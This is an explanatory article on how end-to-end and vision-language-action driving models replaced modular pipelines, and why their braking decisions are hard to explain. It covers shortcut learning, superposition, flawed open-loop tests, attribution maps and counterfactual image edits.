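# Explaining and Debugging End-to-End Self-Driving Systems Built on Foundation Models

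## How does an end-to-end driving model work, and what did it replace?

A self-driving system converts what a car's sensors record into steering, braking and acceleration. For about twenty years, engineers mostly built these systems as a *modular pipeline*, in which one component detects the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move, and another plans a path. Each component produces a result that a person can read. In the last few years, leading developers have moved to *end-to-end driving models*. They train the whole system together, using errors in the final path to adjust every part. Many of the newer models start from a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on broad data, such as images and text from the internet, which developers then adapt to driving.

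When a car with a modular pipeline fails to brake for someone, engineers can usually look up which component went wrong. With an end-to-end model, they may have no comparable record to check. This makes it harder to find the cause of a failure and to confirm that a repair has broken nothing else. It is harder still to argue that the car will be safe in fog or at an unfamiliar kind of junction. Following one ordinary scene through both designs shows why.

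### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

Suppose a car is doing 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a straight street. Twenty metres ahead of its bumper, and 3 metres to the right of its centre line, a pedestrian steps off the kerb and starts across at 1.4 metres per second. An oncoming car is 45 metres away in the other lane. (These figures, and the outputs below, are illustrative.)

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, lay out the classical pipeline as a sequence that runs from sensing and map localisation through perception, prediction and planning to control. Perception, prediction and planning each end in something an engineer can print out:

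| Stage | Readable result |
|---|---|
| Perception (object list) | Pedestrian: 20.0 m ahead, 3.0 m right, walking left at 1.4 m/s. Car: 45.0 m ahead, 3.2 m left, approaching at 9 m/s. |
| Prediction (motion) | Pedestrian: 1.6 m right after 1 s, 0.2 m right after 2 s, 1.2 m left after 3 s. Car: 36, 27 and 18 m ahead at the same moments. |
| Planning (path) | Stay in lane and brake at 3 m/s². Own position: 8.5 m after 1 s, 14.0 m after 2 s, 16.5 m after 3 s. Halt at 16.7 m. |

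The last row is a *trajectory*, the car's planned positions over the next few seconds. A controller turns it into brake pressure and steering angle.

Now suppose the car does not brake. An engineer can use the log to find which component failed. If the object list has no pedestrian in it, perception failed. If the pedestrian is listed but predicted to wait at the kerb, prediction failed. If both entries are right, the planner failed. This is most of what people mean when they call the modular design easy to debug. It has limits, because the components are often neural networks themselves, and the log may show that the detector missed the pedestrian without showing why.

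### The same scene in EMMA

EMMA is a research model from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, built it on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for text and images. It takes in video from cameras all round the car, a route command such as "go straight", and the car's own recent positions. It puts out future positions. In the paper's notation,

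$$O_{\text{trajectory}} = G(T_{\text{intent}}, T_{\text{ego}}, V)$$

where $G$ is the Gemini model, $T_{\text{intent}}$ the route command, $T_{\text{ego}}$ the past positions and $V$ the video. Everything except the video is plain text, coordinates included. Gemini writes its answer one token (a word, or a piece of a number) at a time, and computes the probabilities for each token from the inputs and whatever it has already written.

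For the pedestrian scene, a good answer would be the string "(8.5, 0.0), (14.0, 0.0), (16.5, 0.0)", which is the same path as the modular planner's. The end-to-end model has no counterpart to the two rows above that path in the table. Between the pixels and the first digit, it does a great deal of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and no entry in those lists is labeled "pedestrian". If the car brakes for the right reason, information about the pedestrian must be somewhere in those numbers, but nobody specified where.

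EMMA can also produce readable text. Given a different prompt, it lists the objects in view or the lanes the car could take. It can also write a rationale before the trajectory, naming the important objects and their locations ("pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]" in one of the paper's examples). The model then has both that text and the raw video as input when it computes the trajectory, so the trajectory might not depend on what the text mentions.

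A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a foundation model that takes in images and text and outputs a driving path, often with written reasoning. VLAs are one of several ways to use foundation models for driving. *Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Oksuz, Buburuzan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 methods and divides them into two broad families. In the first, developers adapt the foundation model to plan the path directly, as with EMMA. In the second, the foundation model only guides a separate planner, either during training or on the road.

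Waymo never used EMMA to drive its taxis. Hwang and colleagues list the obstacles: the model cannot combine camera images with lidar (laser ranging) or radar, which makes it less accurate at judging distance, and it needs more computing power than conventional models.

### What "end-to-end" refers to

During training, the network produces a trajectory, and a formula called the loss measures how far it is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the loss to calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers (its *weights*) would reduce the loss, and the training program adjusts each weight accordingly. This repeats over a very large number of scenes.

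In a modular pipeline, developers train each component separately. They train the detector to match boxes that people have drawn around pedestrians, and a missed pedestrian at the kerb counts much the same as one on the far side of a car park. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, notes that developers optimise the detector for a detection score but the planner for safety and comfort. In an end-to-end model, training uses the error in the path to adjust the whole model, including the part that processes the pixels, so that part learns to extract whatever helps the path.

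An end-to-end system doesn't have to be a single undivided network. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Waymo's deployed system, which has three main parts, is an example. Chen and colleagues likewise warn against equating the paradigm with one black box. But dividing a system into modules doesn't guarantee that people can interpret what passes between them. The modules usually pass a *learned representation*, a list of numbers whose meaning is determined by training, instead of the object list used in the old pipeline. Developers who want readable results at these boundaries have to add them deliberately.

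### Learning from human driving, then from consequences

The desired trajectory in the loss most often comes from human driving. In *imitation learning*, the model trains on recordings of human drivers, and the loss is the distance between its output and what the driver did. For its basic planning task, EMMA needs only the car's later positions as training targets. The recording already contains these, so no one has to label objects such as pedestrians.

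That saves a great deal of money, but it loses the reasons for the driver's actions. The recording of the kerb scene shows that the driver braked, but not that the pedestrian was the reason. If the brake lights of a car ahead came on in the same second, a model that responds only to brake lights fits the recording just as well. Chen and colleagues call this problem causal confusion. They also describe covariate shift, a weakness that arises because good drivers rarely drift half out of their lane. The recordings therefore contain few examples of how to get back, and a model that makes a small mistake soon ends up in situations it has hardly trained on.

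*Reinforcement learning* addresses some of this. The model drives, usually in simulation, and a scoring rule rewards or penalises the results. The pedestrian can step off the kerb thousands of times, sometimes later, faster or from behind a van, and the model's weights shift towards behaviour that keeps a safe gap without slamming on the brakes. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that developers usually start with imitation, to get a competent human-like driver, then use reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. Imitation comes first partly because, in the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed, nobody had used reinforcement learning alone to train an end-to-end driver that could compete with imitation, probably because the reward signal is too weak to train the deep networks that process images. Chen and colleagues also warn that simple rewards for making progress and avoiding collisions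 can encourage risky driving.

Imitation learning adjusts the model's weights so that it drives more like people did, and reinforcement learning adjusts them towards behaviour that scored well. Neither method records why any weight has the value it has.

### Testing against a recording, and testing by driving

*Open-loop testing* gives the model a recorded scene, takes its trajectory, and compares it with the path the human driver took. The standard measure is *average displacement error* (ADE), the mean distance between matching points. Say the human driver in the kerb scene braked exactly as in the table, and the model brakes a little late:

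| Time | Human | Model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (8.5, 0.0) | (9.0, 0.0) | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | (14.0, 0.0) | (15.0, 0.0) | 1.0 m |
| 3 s | (16.5, 0.0) | (18.0, 0.0) | 1.5 m |

The ADE is (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.0 metre. A plan that kept the car one metre *behind* the human's position at every point would also score 1.0, although it leaves the pedestrian more room. A plan that matched the human's braking but ran one metre to the left, towards the oncoming car, would get the same score. ADE measures how closely a plan matches what one driver did on one occasion, so it reflects safety only to the extent that matching that driver is safe.

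A deeper limitation of open-loop testing is that the model's choices have no effect. At the next frame the car is back where the human driver put it, so errors never build up. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the method to "stepping into a video replay", in which the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In *closed-loop testing* the model drives, in a simulator or on a road, and its choices affect what it sees next. If it brakes late, the next image shows a pedestrian who is closer. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, warned in his conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that a model's open-loop results can look amazing and still not carry over to how the car drives.

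Closed-loop testing takes more resources because a simulator has to generate what every sensor would have recorded if the car had acted differently. Hwang and colleagues list this among EMMA's obstacles. Tesla uses a second neural network that takes the past images and the car's latest action and generates the next images for eight cameras. The test is then only as reliable as the images this large learned model generates.

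### Why the companies changed over

Elluswamy said in the 2025 talk that Tesla had used explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values is really difficult." For example, the planner in the first table has the car brake at 3 m/s², and somebody had to choose that number or write a rule to set it. Braking earlier is smoother but can feel timid, braking later is uncomfortable, and the right balance depends on speed and situation. His other example was a Tesla steering around a large puddle through the oncoming lane, which a rule would normally forbid but which is sensible when the road is empty and the view is clear.

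The other complaint was about the interfaces between modules. An object list can hold only the kinds of information its designers anticipated. If it has no field for whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, the planner cannot take that into account, even if the camera recorded it clearly. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov made a similar point to Understanding AI, saying that one cannot list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Hwang and colleagues add that engineers define these interfaces with particular scenarios in mind, so the interfaces work poorly in new ones.

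*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) argues more firmly that modules are easier for developers to debug but have a low ceiling on what they can achieve. In both talks, Elluswamy's evidence was mainly video of cars driving cleverly. The videos are decent evidence that rules are hard to write, but weaker evidence that modular systems have a low ceiling, since he showed no modular system of similar scale and data for comparison. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that the end-to-end approach is "seductive" to manufacturers, partly because it removes the cost of labelling objects by hand. He also called it dangerous for safety. Dolgov said a single-network design like EMMA makes it very easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

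### Who drives end-to-end in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the clearest example of the switch to an end-to-end model. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the change to version 12, in 2024, when one neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla completed the switch at the end of September 2024. Version 15 began reaching customers on November 21, 2026. Its release notes, quoted in Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026), announce upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". Private owners must still supervise the car at all times, according to Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. In June 2026, Elluswamy said that Tesla was also running unsupervised taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

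Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, makes a similar claim. Its president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that a single network takes in sensor data and produces driving actions. But Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and could find no details of what it does.

Waymo also trains its deployed model end-to-end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes passing the training signal back through the whole model while keeping explicit objects and road elements as additional outputs. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Nvidia's DRIVE AV, announced as a driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, pairs an end-to-end model for the core driving with what Nvidia calls a parallel classical safety stack. Nvidia also publishes Alpamayo, a family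 of vision-language-action models (VLAs) that write out their reasoning. All four companies now train end-to-end, and Waymo and Nvidia have disclosed that they use separate safety checks.

### Opaque internals and withheld internals

People who complain that they cannot see inside these systems may mean that the models are *opaque* or that their internals are *withheld*. A model is opaque if nobody can put its internal computation into terms a person understands, even with full access to the weights. Its internals are withheld if the developer has them and outsiders do not. A secret hand-written planner is withheld but not opaque, because any competent programmer who got hold of the code could understand it. Publishing a VLA's weights does not make it any less opaque.

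For the developer's own engineers, the only problem is opacity. They have the model's weights and the recordings, and can rerun the kerb scene as often as they like, but they may still not know why the car braked late.

A supervising driver has about a second to learn whether the car is going to stop. A display might help with that, though publishing the model's weights would not. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes how FSD version 15 draws the street around the car and marks where the car plans to turn or park. But Elluswamy's 2025 talk treats every output other than the control actions as auxiliary, and showing a pedestrian on the screen doesn't prove that the braking decision took the pedestrian into account.

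A crash investigator's first problem is withheld information. The manufacturer normally holds the sensor recording, the exact software version and the means to replay the recording through that software. With all of these, the investigator can establish what the car did, and probably what it would have done if, for example, a pedestrian had stepped out a second earlier. But the model's computation is still as opaque to the investigator as it is to the manufacturer's engineers, who have more experience with it.

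Regulators can order a company to disclose test results and basic facts about its design, which can be hard to establish from outside. Tesla claims that version 15 improves its rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but Faisal points out that the company has published neither the underlying rate nor the data. Yoshida's article consists largely of experts trying to infer from the behaviour of Waymo's cars whether the company had switched to an end-to-end model. Disclosure would settle such questions, but it would not make the model's weights readable. A regulator who obtained the weights would still have to judge the system mostly by how it drives.

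## Why can a single driving decision not be read off the model?

The developer's engineers may not know why the car braked, even if they can see every number the model computed. This is partly because of how the network stores information and partly because of what training can and cannot teach. Some decisions also have more than one sufficient cause. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

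### Intermediate values with no agreed meaning

The parts of an end-to-end model pass each other vectors (lists of numbers) that, unlike the old object list, have no written specification. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) points out that engineers therefore lose the interfaces where they used to test one module at a time. Instead, they debug by repeatedly adding new data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

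An argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) implies that in some layers the individual numbers do not stand for anything that engineers could work out afterwards. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the next layer computes braking as $3a + b$. If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the result is 7. If the first layer instead outputs the sum $s = a + b$ and the difference $d = a - b$, and the next layer computes $2s + d$, the numbers for the same scene are 3 and 1, but the result is still 7.

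The two networks brake identically in every possible scene. But if $a$ tracked the distance to a pedestrian in the first network, no single number tracks it in the second. The training loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't favor either network.

The argument doesn't apply to every layer. Many layers process each number separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero, so mixing the numbers beforehand would change the result. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word *neuron* for numbers processed this way. A neuron sometimes corresponds to one recognisable thing in the input, but often it doesn't. The usual explanation is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons.

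### Several features in one neuron

A *feature* is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a pedestrian. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*.

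Three features in two neurons is a case small enough to check by hand. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, work it through with colours, and their three vectors, 120 degrees apart, serve just as well for a street:

$$\text{pedestrian} = (1, 0), \quad \text{brake lights} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \text{red light} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

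If two features are present, the network stores the sum of their vectors. The next layer recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Present in the scene | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered: pedestrian, brake lights, red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
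| Brake lights | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red light | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Pedestrian and brake lights | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so an engineer who reads −0.5 there cannot tell brake lights from a red light. The network can still separate the two because the next layer uses both neurons. When all three features are present, they cancel, and the stored vector is the same as for an empty road.

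The scheme therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that few features are present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many can be present in an idealised model where each feature is either present or absent. With $d$ neurons and well-spread directions, the next layer can recover any combination of up to $\sqrt{d}$ features, ignoring constant factors. For random combinations, the limit is much higher, around $d / \log n$ for $n$ features in total, with a small chance of error.

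How much of this happens in a real driving model is less certain. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists other ways a neuron can come to represent several features. Whatever the cause, engineers cannot treat one neuron's value as a sign that one kind of object is present. The main attempted remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a small added network meant to separate the features again.

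### Shortcuts, and the car's own motion

Even if engineers could name every feature, they might find the model braking for the wrong reason, such as the brake lights ahead and not the pedestrian. This causal confusion comes from a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. The classic account, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), describes a hypothetical model trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can fit the recordings by braking when that light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

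To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate players of simple video games, and gave some of the networks the player's previous action as an extra input. In *Pong*, these networks predicted the player's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when they played. They found the same pattern in other researchers' earlier work on driving in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than a model without them, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

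*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the most common version the *copycat problem*, in which the imitator repeats the previous action. Training can favour this. For example, suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at 10 frames a second. The driver holds the brake for the first 299 frames and pulls away in the 300th, when the light is green. Repeating the previous action is right on 299 of the 300 frames, or 99.7%.

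A second model that responds to the light but misreads it on three frames scores only 99%. In open-loop testing, the copying rule recovers from its one mistake because the next frame supplies the human driver's last action, which is now "go". In closed-loop driving, the rule copies the car's own last action, which was "hold the brake", so the car never drives off.

For 299 frames, the copying rule also produces the same behaviour as a model that waits because the light is red. Nobody could use the recorded trajectories to tell the two apart.

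Between 2023 and 2024, researchers found that something similar had been inflating scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network with no cameras at all. From the car's past path and speed alone, it matched planners that processed images, and cut the average error by about 20%. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path as well and used only *ego status*, meaning the car's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn, plus the driving command. The average distance from the human driver's path came out as follows:

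| Planner | Cameras | Ego status in planner | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | No | Yes | 0.35 m |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m |
| Drive straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m |
| UniAD, no ego status | Yes | No | 1.03 m |
| VAD, no ego status | Yes | No | 1.25 m |

When Li and colleagues fed blank images to VAD, a leading end-to-end model at the time, its object detection collapsed but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set the speed input to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd.

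Much of this comes from the test. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, where keeping the current speed is usually correct. The distance measure also did not penalise the ego-status planner for running over the kerb more often than UniAD. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues for keeping open-loop tests because they still separate good planners from bad ones in turns. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but nobody can tell from a good overall score what a model was responding to.

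Foundation models have not removed the problem. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the images from the input to Impromptu-VLA, an openly available driving model. Its open-loop error rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In closed-loop simulation its safety score fell by 14.6%, so the images mattered more once the model had to drive. But this is only one model, and it performed poorly in that simulation even with images, crashing in 76.6% of runs. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that vision-language models asked about motion in driving scenes relied heavily on the car's speed as given in the prompt, even when that speed was false and the images could have revealed the error.

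The most careful evidence comes from *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested Alpamayo-1.5, one of Nvidia's VLAs, on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane. A simple classifier, given the model's internal visual data, could tell the two scenes apart almost perfectly (0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The data therefore contained information about the obstacle, but 58.1% of the planned paths still ran into it.

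They then removed one input at a time on recordings of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. Removing the car's recent motion shifted the plan along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. This ratio should be read with caution, because any sensible plan depends on current speed, and a model without that information will put the car in the wrong place. Stronger evidence comes from 24 closed-loop scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle. It slowed by only about 2 metres per second and hit the vehicle in 13 of them.

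Cercola and colleagues also showed that the model could brake. Without changing its weights, they pushed each path, as the model generated it, towards stopping short of the obstacle, whose exact position they supplied. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell to zero. All the hazards were simulated, so these figures can't be used to estimate crash rates on real roads.

### When two causes would each suffice

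Suppose a model has learned only the right cues, and its car is approaching a red light behind another car that is braking. Either cue alone would be enough to make the model brake. If an engineer edits only the red light out of the images, the model still brakes because of the car in front, and if the engineer removes only that car, the model still brakes because of the light. An engineer who tests one object at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that neither affected the decision.

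Common definitions of a cause have this problem. In *CausalDriveBench*, a set of test questions about causes in driving scenes, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call an object *active* if removing it over the preceding two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. This works for a lone pedestrian. But if the light and the car in front would each produce the same braking, removing either one alone would change nothing, so the definition, taken literally, makes neither active.

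In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese technology company Baidu trained a model that received its directions twice, as a detailed route and as a distant target point. When they edited either one alone, the simulated car drove much as before. When they edited both, the car followed the false directions, even the wrong way down a road. But when they set one input to zero, the driving score fell from 95.30 to 20.64 without the route and to 32.64 without the target point. Each input therefore seemed vital when deleted, even though editing it alone had made little difference.

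In the same experiment, deleting the list of obstacles barely changed the score (94.86), and the paper concluded that the list was insignificant. But obstacles plainly matter to driving, so the model probably still had the same information from its cameras and lidar.

The obvious remedy is to change inputs in combination. Besides the original scene, this takes three tests for two candidate causes, 1,023 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. Engineers can use common sense to shorten the list of candidates, but they may remove the shortcut they are looking for. Even a complete set of tests would not identify a single reason for the braking, because the light and the car were each enough to cause it. Data for checking such answers is scarce. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) note in *Rashomon in the Streets* that no extensive driving dataset labels several causes for one action.

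### Equal scores, different cues

The 299 frames at the red light fit at least three rules: wait while the light is red, repeat the last action, or wait while the car in front (if there is one) shows its brake lights. A problem is *underspecified* when the training data and test scores don't determine which of several rules a model has learned. The term became widely used after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Which rule a network learns can depend on random factors in training, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026).

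Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, showed this in a toy world small enough to check exhaustively. They trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert taxi driver, who has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random seed. In 82 of them, the resulting behaviour was identical in every situation the taxi could reach. Yet the ranking of inputs by influence differed. In some networks the fuel level came second and in others the taxi's position did. The authors then took five of these networks and asked for more jobs than the training task had required:

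| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Each figure is the probability of finishing every job. No test on five jobs could have distinguished these networks, because their behaviour did not differ.

Spieker and colleagues looked for the same effect in real driving scenes from nuScenes. They trained 100 decision-tree models, all within 2% of one another in performance, to predict the car's action from the positions and motion of the objects around it. For the same correct prediction, the models differed markedly in which details counted most. People can read decision trees, so the disagreement did not arise because the models were opaque. Some of it may be harmless, since when two details always occur together,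 a model can rely on either or both and make the same prediction. The models were also far smaller than a VLA and received a tidy description of the scene instead of images.

Underspecification means that a good score is no evidence of which cue a model uses, and that an explanation of one version may not hold for the next. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed could produce a model that drives the same on every test but brakes in response to different cues.

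### What a satisfactory explanation would contain

An explanation of one decision has to state which inputs, if changed, would have changed the action, and through what internal steps they had their effect. The first half is a claim about scenes that never happened, so a recording alone cannot settle it. Someone has to change the scene and run the model again. Cercola and colleagues write the comparison as

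$$\Delta_h(e) = D\big(q(z(o_{h_1}, e)),\; q(z(o_{h_0}, e))\big)$$

Here $o_{h_1}$ is the sensor input with the hazard present, $o_{h_0}$ is the input for the same scene without it, and $e$ is the car's recent motion, which is the same in both. The trajectory generator receives the internal representation $z$ and produces a range of trajectories $q$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such ranges are. If $\Delta_h(e)$ is near zero, the hazard on its own made almost no difference to the plan.

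For the pedestrian at the kerb, the first half of an explanation might be that the model would have driven on if the pedestrian had been removed and the car was still doing 10 metres per second, but would still have braked if the oncoming car had been removed. If the brake lights of a car ahead had also come on, the engineers would need to remove the pedestrian and the brake lights separately and then together, because either one alone might have been enough to make the model brake. They would also need to vary the car's own recent motion, to check that the model wasn't braking only because it had already started to.

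The second half concerns what happens inside the model. Engineers would have to alter the internal pattern that represents the pedestrian, see the braking weaken, and then trace the effect layer by layer to the trajectory. Finding information about the pedestrian in some layer is not enough, because information can be recoverable from a model without guiding its actions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) makes this point about robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and the information about obstacles in Alpamayo is another example.

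The right repair depends on which of these steps failed. If the model never registers the obstacle, it may need better cameras or more examples of such obstacles. If it registers the obstacle but the trajectory generator cannot produce a hard stop, the generator needs work. If perception and the generator both work, as Cercola and colleagues concluded for Alpamayo-1.5, the fault lies in the connection between them. They do not trace the fault further, and their equations leave the step that combines vision with the car's motion as an unspecified function $F$.

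## What do tools that look inside a trained model show?

Engineers with full access to a driving model can look for the cause of a decision in three main ways. They can compute which pixels the output is sensitive to, edit the scene until the decision changes, or break the model's internal activity into features that a person might be able to name. The test for each method is whether it can explain why the car at the kerb braked.

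### Attribution maps

An *attribution map*, or heatmap, colours each part of the camera image by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses backpropagation, the same algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. Engineers leave the weights alone and continue the calculation back to the pixels. If $B$ is the planned braking and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, they compute

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x_i}$$

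which is the rate at which braking would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with large values, positive or negative, get the strongest colours.

Suppose the map highlights the pedestrian. The engineers then know that small changes to those pixels would alter the braking, but they don't know whether the model is responding to a person about to cross, an obstacle of any kind, or a dark upright shape near a kerb. All three would give the same map here, but a model that responds to dark upright shapes would also brake for a postbox.

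The map can also miss a cause, because a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change and removing a pedestrian is a large one. For example, a hypothetical model might brake at $B = 3\min(1, p + r)$ metres per second squared, where $p$ and $r$ measure, from 0 to 1, the evidence for a pedestrian and for a red light. When both are 1, their sum is 2, and a small change to either leaves the braking at 3. Both derivatives are therefore zero, so the map is blank over the pedestrian and the red light, even though only they made the car brake.

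Some methods avoid this by dividing up the output itself. Motzkus and Bernhard used one called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score that the model gives to its chosen trajectory and passes that score back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$r_i = r \cdot \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

Here $r$ is the amount to be divided among $n$ units, and $c_i$ is the contribution of unit $i$, its value times its weight. In the invented model, the pedestrian and the red light would each get half. That is better than a blank map, but a reader could conclude that removing one would halve the braking, when it would change nothing.

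Motzkus and Bernhard list other ways these maps can mislead. A model may respond to the lighting, the weather or the layout of the whole scene, none of which is confined to one spot in the image, or to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. In one of the models they studied, the structure of the image-processing layers also tended to produce strong colours in the middle of the picture, which could obscure the real signal.

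An object's absence is even harder to show on a heatmap. The same model gives its highest traffic-light score when the scene has no traffic light, so a heatmap of that score has no object to highlight. An engineer who asks why a car did *not* brake will often face this problem.

Developers sometimes display a network's *attention* instead, meaning the weights with which it combines information from different parts of the image. Attention maps have a similar weakness. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which models often attended to the right region of an image and still answered a question about it wrongly. Both kinds of map are an easy way to find possible causes, but testing a possible cause requires changing the scene.

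### Counterfactual images

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a *counterfactual explanation* as the smallest meaningful change to an input that produces a different output. The word "meaningful" rules out adversarial attacks, which can flip a model's output by changing pixels in a way that means nothing to a person. For the kerb scene, a good counterfactual might be the same street with the pedestrian standing back from the edge, so the car drives on.

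Researchers usually search for such images with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a procedure that adds noise to the original photograph and then removes it, using two penalties to guide each step. One penalty is high while the model under study still gives its original answer, and the other grows as the picture becomes less like the original. When both are low, the result is a similar photograph for which the model gives a different answer.

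That method needs gradients from the model under study. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) presents a method that needs only the model's outputs, which would suit a crash investigator who could run the software but not inspect its internals. Both methods were designed for classifiers, where a change in the predicted class is easy to identify. Braking varies continuously, so engineers would first have to choose a threshold for what counts as a changed decision, such as planned braking below 0.5 m/s².

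*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools most directly to a driving model. The researchers built a small planner with one front camera and trained it on Waymo's public recordings. For each of 1,000 scenes, an object detector listed what was there, a vision-language model proposed one plausible edit, and an image editor carried it out, which produced 615 edited images. The researchers chose the types of edit in advance instead of searching for the smallest one. They kept the car's recent motion and route command the same, so any change in the plan had to come from the image. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop.

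The weak point is the editor. In one failed case, Gagvani and colleagues asked for a stop sign, and the editor put it in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If the planned path changes after such an edit, it is unclear whether the sign or the missing cars changed it. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) reduces the problem by using a heatmap to mark the smallest region that needs editing and leaving the rest alone. However, a pedestrian's shadow or reflection in a shop window can lie outside that region. For a car with several cameras, the edit would also have to be consistent across all of them and from one frame to the next.

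Another limitation is that most of the edits added pedestrians, which is less useful than removing them when an engineer wants to learn why a car braked. Gagvani and colleagues added pedestrians to 145 scenes but removed them from only 14, and they left the removals out of their main analysis.

A simulator avoids all these faults because it can render the same street twice, with and without the pedestrian. Theodoridis and colleagues made their image pairs this way in the CARLA driving simulator. However, the images are synthetic, and a model may respond to them differently than to camera images.

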